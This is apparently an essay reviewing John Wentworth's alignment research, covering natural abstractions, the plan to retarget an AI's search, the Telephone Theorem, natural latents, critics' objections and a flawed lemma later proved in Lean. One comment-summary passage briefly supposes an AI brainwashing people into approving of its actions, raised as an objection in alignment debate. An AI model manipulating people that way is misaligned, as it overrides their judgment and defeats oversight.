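Someone else showed that the example is less secure than it looks. The leaked radio signal and the device's electricity use might each reveal nothing about a secret key, yet reveal it completely when combined. Mutual information is still the right concept, but the engineer has to apply it to everything the eavesdropper can observe, taken together.

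These are problems with the illustration, but for alignment it matters more whether human values have a True Name at all. Steiner thought that both values and whatever picks them out are "messy and contingent". Wentworth answered that things often look messy until someone understands them, as biology had once looked to him. He argued that the economic value of a nail is also complicated, yet competitive markets and reputations reliably produce good nails, and economists have a simple theory of when markets work. Steiner replied that this breaks down if the factory owner is clever enough. Wentworth said the theory was useful precisely because people can use it to predict when markets will fail.

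Another commenter raised what seems to be the most serious objection, that deciding what an AI should do about people's values is partly an ethical question. People's preferences are inconsistent and easy to manipulate, so an AI can't simply satisfy them. It also can't aim for whatever people will approve of afterwards, because it could brainwash them into approving. Someone tried to write a simple rule that avoids these problems, but admitted that it probably had "tons of failure modes". The nail market doesn't help much here, because buyers already know what they want nails for.

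The choice may also be less stark than Wentworth makes it. One commenter suggested that alignment could be easy, impossible without exact concepts, or anywhere in between, depending on how much oversight an AI needs during training before it does what its overseers intend. In the middle of that range, careful use of imperfect methods might be enough. The nail story doesn't show where on the range real AIs lie.

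LessWrong's editors featured the post, and one commenter thought it explained the motivation for agent foundations better than anything else they had read. But Wentworth wrote in the introduction that it "mostly fails", because it gives the abstract case without showing how researchers actually arrive at the field's questions.

### Giving an AI's search a new target

"Just Retarget The Search", also from 2022, describes how people might use a good theory once they had one. It assumes that a capable AI will contain a general search process that can look for ways to achieve many different goals, much as a navigation app can plan a route to any address. Researchers would find this process and, if natural abstraction holds, a concept close to what they want the AI to pursue. They would then make that concept the target of the search, so they wouldn't need noisy ratings or a description of human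 values written from scratch.

The proposal fails if minds have no place where a new goal can be set. In the comments on *The Plan – 2025 Update*, one critic imagined a clever person alone on a desert island for 50 years, with plenty of food. The critic asked whether a neuroscientist could make one small change to the person's brain so that they spent much of that time on a particular problem in number theory. The person would eventually wonder why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions would probably also make them bad at mathematics, since they need to judge which questions are worth pursuing. The critic expected an AI's values to be spread through its mind in the same way, and thought replacing them might be about as hard as building a new mind with the right ones.

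A defender of the idea pointed out that people can easily plan for goals they don't have. Most people, for example, could plan a bank robbery about as well as a holiday. People also redirect the same abilities all the time when they solve a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones. The critic agreed that people can do this for about ten minutes, but not for a lifetime. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems, though still not about human values.

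Both sides were reasoning from human minds, which may be poor guides to AIs. Still, the exchange shows that the proposal needs more than an AI with a search process that can take on any task. The AI must also keep pursuing its new target as it learns, reflects and perhaps changes itself.

Another commenter doubted that the right target would be there to find, for much the same reasons as Yudkowsky and Byrnes. The commenter gave love and humour as examples of concepts that may depend on having a human mind.

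### How Wentworth has judged his own progress

Wentworth has published an update on the plan every December since 2022. Two of the updates competed in the Review as posts, but they contain his own assessment of his work.

In *The Plan – 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that things were going "pretty well". He said he had privately expected the plan to take about eight years, three for the central theory and five to make it work in practice. The theory had gone considerably faster than expected and the practice a little slower, which he admitted could mean the theory was losing touch with reality. The algorithms he had hoped to demonstrate by mid-2022 did not exist. He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of black and white cells, and it "basically did not work". A more limited attempt on a small image-generating network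 went better. In the 2022 Review, one reviewer welcomed the idea of yearly reflection on one's own alignment work but did not assess the results.

*The Plan – 2023 Version* changed the second step. Wentworth kept the work on agency and abstraction, but its immediate purpose was now interpretability that would still work on new kinds of AI. Researchers would then look through an AI's concepts for a good target and retarget its search toward it. Ambitious value learning was no longer a fixed step, so the target could be something other than human values. He described this as one of many possible routes and said he was working on obstacles that most of them share. Working on shared obstacles is sensible when nobody knows which route will work, but it makes the plan harder to judge, because no single failure would count against it.

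Wentworth became much gloomier at the end of 2024, and now put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He had largely given up on his forecast that the field would soon agree on its questions and tools, two years before it was due. That forecast had supported much of his original optimism. He and Lorell had also spent three or four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor that would let users change things such as the position of one person's head. It did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they called the project a major mistake. They estimated that they would have to become three or four times as productive to be on track.

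His AGI timeline had split into two scenarios. If the new "reasoning" models were overrated, which he thought more likely, AGI was about ten years away and AI would probably slump within a year or so. If they weren't, AI might be able to improve itself within two or three years, and people would have to hand much of alignment research over to AI. No slump came in 2025 or 2026, which counts against the scenario he favoured.

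*The Plan – 2025 Update* keeps the 2023 plan and is mostly about what Wentworth and Lorell still didn't understand. After two years spent mainly on natural latents, their mathematical account of natural abstraction, they were looking for the next major piece of theory without knowing what it would be. They described two places to look: the physical world, where they wanted to know what makes some summaries better than others, and the inside of trained networks, where they hoped to find general laws for how patterns in the world end up represented. They knew less about the networks and called that problem "wide open".

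One of their questions about the physical world is why engineers and scientists so often describe things with diagrams of boxes and connecting lines. A commenter suggested that the reason might be that people can keep track of only a few interactions at once, rather than anything about the world itself. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, since it would need a vast number of arrows. If so, some summaries that people find natural would be natural only to minds with human limits.

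The 2025 update gives no new odds or dates, although a commenter asked how Wentworth's timelines had changed. By his private estimate from 2021, the central theory should have been finished around the end of 2024. A year after that, he and Lorell described natural latents as its first core piece. Another commenter thought they were trying to reach a general theory from too few examples and progressing far more slowly than their own estimates required.

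## The mathematics of natural abstraction and how it was judged

Wentworth set out to test the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021, in "Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro". He proposed to simulate a realistic system in detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts of the simulation fits into a few numbers. He then wanted an algorithm that would learn every abstraction available in an environment, and an efficient way to check whether a given mind had learned a particular one. This was the abstraction "thermometer" that "The Plan" later relied on.

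Several commenters doubted that even humans share the same abstractions. One described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, though it sometimes doesn't exist. The navigators, in turn, had great trouble with Western maps. The commenter concluded that concepts depend heavily on people's tasks and tools.

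Wentworth answered a similar doubt by saying that minds need not all use the same abstractions. People on an equatorial island, for example, may never form the concept of snow. He claimed only that the possible abstractions are roughly discrete, so two minds that both have a concept very close to snow have the same one. This would explain how people learn a word from a few examples. The navigators don't contradict this weaker claim, but the claim doesn't settle whether an AI would have the particular concepts that people need it to have.

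### The Telephone Theorem

After six months of research, Wentworth described his progress in "Project Update". He had mainly produced theory, above all the Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. According to the theorem, information survives indefinitely along a chain of noisy messages only if it is carried by quantities that each message passes on exactly.

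Suppose a message consists of two random bits. Each player copies the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After one step, the second bit still carries 0.53 bits of information about its starting value. After ten steps, it matches that value about 55% of the time and carries about 0.008 bits. The first bit still carries one full bit of information after any number of steps.

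In general, let *X*<sub>0</sub> be the original message and *X*<sub>*n*</sub> the version after *n* steps, where each version depends only on the one before. The mutual information between *X*<sub>0</sub> and *X*<sub>*n*</sub> can never rise, because no player can restore what an earlier player lost. It also can't fall below zero, so it approaches a limit. In that limit, *X*<sub>*n*+1</sub> contains as much information about the original as *X*<sub>*n*</sub>, and someone should assign the same probabilities to the possible original messages whichever of the two versions they see. The chain therefore passes those probabilities on exactly.

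The theorem's weakness is that it describes only the limit. If players flipped the second bit once in a million steps, more than half of its information would survive 100,000 steps, although all of it would eventually disappear. The theorem doesn't determine how far information must travel in a real system before the limit is a good approximation.

Wentworth also generalised the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an older result in statistics. In the original theorem, if many observations are independent once some hidden parameter is known, and a short summary contains everything they reveal about that parameter, then they follow a distribution from a mathematically simple class called the exponential family. For coin flips, the number of heads is such a summary. Wentworth wanted to use this result to work out what natural abstractions look like.

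In the 2021 Review, one reviewer called the project introduced in "Project Intro" very worthy but found the post hard for beginners. The reviewer also asked what would count as success or failure. This was a good question because when attempts to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life failed, nobody had specified in advance how to tell whether the algorithm was at fault or the hypothesis was wrong.

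### Two critiques from 2023

The most thorough examination of the programme, *Natural Abstractions* (2023) by Jenner, Lang and Chan, appeared outside the Review's discussion. After checking their understanding with Wentworth, they supplied formal proofs of his two theorems. They also criticised the programme's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. Wentworth had stated most of his definitions and proofs informally, which made it easy to mistake a conjecture for a proved result.

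They also distinguished the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of mathematics, based on information that is conserved or repeated in many places, describes those abstractions. People tended to confuse the two. Wentworth's theorems concern the second claim, so even a flawless proof of them would not show that an AI learns what people learn.

Jenner and colleagues found mixed evidence for the first claim. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, but some features appear in one network and not another. In one experiment, networks with the same design learned different representations even though they were trained on the same data in the same order. Brains also vary, as some animals have a pinwheel-like arrangement of cells in the visual cortex that others lack.

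The claim that abstractions are discrete also needs support. One mind might track a gear's speed and temperature separately, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights slightly gives another possible abstraction, so there is a continuous range of them. Wentworth needs a reason why minds would use only a few.

Nate Soares of MIRI shared Wentworth's hope but wrote a harsher critique. He gave the example of predicting the speed of one particle in a box of gas after a long time. Even a superintelligence would have to either simulate the whole box almost perfectly or fall back on the average energy. Soares hoped that concepts such as "window" might work a little like energy, but he found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he examined them.

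One of Wentworth's ideas was that the abstraction "window" consists of what someone could infer about one window from all the others. Soares worried that this was circular, since it requires already knowing which objects are windows. The supporting theorem describes a process that starts with an infinite list of variables and repeatedly redraws one of them at random, given the values of the rest. The abstraction is whatever this process never changes. Given that abstraction, any finite amount of information about the system becomes independent of variables far enough along the list.

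Soares built an example in which the infinite case behaved differently from every finite approximation. Wentworth agreed that this could happen and that the theorem needed infinitely many variables. Soares protested, "There are only finitely many windows!" Wentworth defended his informal style as that of a physicist, but Soares replied that physicists' equations usually work in finite cases and cause trouble only at infinity. Soares thought the theorem could probably be repaired. He objected separately that the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result assumes a short summary exists, when the hard part is to explain why one should.

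By Soares's account, Wentworth changed his mind during their conversation about a related claim, that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because they can refuse certain gains. For example, if someone offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then the reverse, Alice vetoes the first and Bob the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that sensible traders would accept both, or agree beforehand to share the proceeds. The exchange supports his advice to test Wentworth's general claims on very small examples, though it doesn't refute the work on abstraction.

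### Natural latents

At the end of 2023, Wentworth and Lorell published *Natural Latents: The Math*, a new framework that they said handled approximation well, unlike their earlier work. They define a natural latent by two conditions relating a latent variable *Λ* to two parts of the world, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.

- Mediation: *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given *Λ*.
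- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to determine *Λ*.

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because anyone who already knows it learns nothing about the second batch from the first. It satisfies redundancy only approximately. If the coin is nearly fair, either batch can be used to estimate the bias to within about 1.6 percentage points, which is enough to determine a suitably rounded value unless the bias is close to a rounding boundary.

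Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state the theory most clearly in *Natural Latents*, a later paper with nearly the same title. Its first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. To see why, suppose *Λ* makes the two parts independent and *Λ*′ can be computed from either part. Given *Λ*, the two computations of *Λ*′ are independent, yet they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if they are constant, so *Λ* must determine *Λ*′. A commentary, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, gives a short alternative proof.

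The theorem also holds approximately. If *ε*<sub>med</sub> and *ε*<sub>red</sub> measure how far the two conditions fail, then

*H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) ≤ *ε*<sub>med</sub> + 2*ε*<sub>red</sub>,

where *H*(*Λ*′ | *Λ*) is the uncertainty about *Λ*′ that remains once *Λ* is known. For the coin, let *Λ* be the bias and *Λ*′ be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch usually reveals this too, except when the coin is almost fair. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. Since the bias satisfies mediation exactly, the theorem guarantees that it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

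For translation between minds, suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>, and each has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. If Alice's latent is natural, it must be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses. Only natural latents guarantee such a translation under these assumptions. Bob could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself or *X*<sub>2</sub> itself as his latent, since either trivially accounts for the connection, and Alice's latent can be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy.

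This answers Soares's objection about infinity, because the theorem applies to two finite sets of observations and has an explicit error bound. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, but Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining many observations into two large groups, as with the coin. The 2025 paper also includes formal proofs of its theorems, which are different from the two that Jenner, Lang and Chan had to formalise themselves.

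The circularity that worried Soares is harder to remove. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts. A commenter on the 2023 post asked about three boxes of doughnuts, all with the same mix of sizes but only two with the same mix of flavours. Treating each doughnut as one variable hides the mix of sizes that all three boxes share. Another commenter suggested separating size from flavour, but worried that with enough freedom to divide things up, an algorithm could find an "abstraction" in any heap of unrelated objects. Someone else answered that space and time already divide the world. That division works for two chunks of gas, but it is less obvious that it works for windows, or for whatever parts of the world a concept like honesty summarises.

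The requirement of identical predictions is also strict. Wentworth and Lorell found that two agents whose predictions differ very slightly can have natural latents that differ much more. An AI that predicts far better than people will disagree with them about some observations, and the guarantee covers only the parts where they agree. Even there, the theorem shows only that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, not that the information is easy to find in Bob's head or in a neural network.

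Some systems have no useful natural latent. In the exact case, two parts that determine the same *Λ* can never give conflicting values for it, so some combinations of observations must be impossible. If every combination is possible, an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent, and then it contains no information. Real examples therefore depend on some combinations being very unlikely rather than impossible, such as one region of a gas in equilibrium being at 10°C and another at 20°C.

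The claim that different minds will converge on natural latents still rests on plausibility arguments. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two parts, and the largest that can be recovered from either. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to favour the first property and systems that must cope with missing data to favour the second. They also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar representations. Their case is reasonable, but Jenner and colleagues' main distinction still applies, because the theorems concern the variables an agent has, not the ones it will learn.

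### What the reviewers thought

In the 2023 Review, one reviewer of *Natural Latents: The Math* said it deserved to be remembered as "a LessWrong classic". The reviewer argued that many problems come down to connecting two very different models of the world, and that natural latents are variables one should expect to find in both. The reviewer considered it an open question which environments and agents produce many natural latents. The reviewer next wanted a theorem showing that an agent with limited resources will learn a model whose parts match real structures, and predicting which parts will stay the same as more data arrive.

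Another reviewer gave the post a 4 rather than a 9. The reviewer sometimes used the idea in conversation to notice when people were mixing levels, since one person's chat with ChatGPT, for example, is too small an observation to reveal much about how society will respond to AI. But the reviewer had not got much value from the idea so far and admitted that ordinary diagrams of probabilistic dependence might have taught the same lesson.

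A different criticism came from a former scientist, who commented that the existence of natural latents seemed "blindingly obvious" because scientists find variables like temperature and pressure all the time. The commenter had never worried that an AI's physics would lack natural latents, but was glad to have a proof that they are essentially unique. Neither the comment nor the two reviews discussed the hardest cases for alignment, such as human values, where nobody has shown that a natural latent exists.

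### A failed proof and its replacement

The 2023 post used a looser form of redundancy. Once someone has seen one part, the other must provide no more information about *Λ*, but *Λ* may remain uncertain. Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the stricter condition a deterministic natural latent. The exact bias of the coin is roughly a stochastic natural latent. One batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias and the other adds only about half a bit, but the two together still don't determine it exactly.

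The looser condition gave weaker guarantees, and Wentworth and Lorell called an earlier paper based on it "mediocre" in the forum post announcing the 2025 paper. They wanted to prove that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too. A commenter on the proof they eventually published gave the example of room temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Neither observation shows the exact temperature, but if both change at the same point, each shows whether the temperature is above or below that point.

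In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof. They published their own proof that August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected it to be "foundational" for almost everything they did next with natural latents. The proof relied on a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed in the lemma that a new latent, made by drawing a value of *Λ* at random using only what one part reveals about it, would satisfy redundancy with an error at most nine times that of *Λ*.

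Two other researchers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, showed in October that this was false. The proof shrank the errors towards zero and then used an approximation that works when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. But shrinking 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.0002 and 0.0001 makes their difference tiny while still leaving one twice the other, so the approximation fails. Gillen and Harwood found a case where the error grew more than tenfold, and later one where it could grow by any factor. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases on their own computer and dismissed them as rounding errors. Once convinced, they said there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

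They turned out to be too pessimistic. The main theorems of the 2025 paper define redundancy in the strict way from the start and don't use the lemma. Within weeks, Lorell proved a version of the lemma with a different measure of error. In August 2026, after about a month of work with AI models, Lorell published a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that a stochastic natural latent does imply a deterministic one. A commenter who had independently written out the conjecture in Lean used Lorell's proof to prove that version too.

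The theorem bounds the deterministic latent's total error by a constant times the stochastic latent's total error. Lorell's first constant was 1,771, so a stochastic latent with an error of 0.001 bits guaranteed a deterministic one with an error of at most 1.77 bits, which is more information than a yes-or-no variable can hold. Others soon reduced the constant to 96, which lowers that bound to 0.096 bits, and showed that the constant can't be lower than about 1.95. One commenter extended the result to any number of parts.

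Someone asked for a stronger theorem in which the deterministic latent must satisfy mediation at least as well as the stochastic one. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which a stochastic latent reveals a bit with small probability and otherwise reveals nothing. This slightly weakens the connection between the parts while barely worsening redundancy. A deterministic latent can't do this because it must reveal the bit either always or never.

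Lorell thought the proof was too ugly to write out in prose and wanted a simpler one that would show how to construct the deterministic latent. A commenter who had used a lot of computing power on the problem doubted that it was particularly important for the wider study of natural abstraction.
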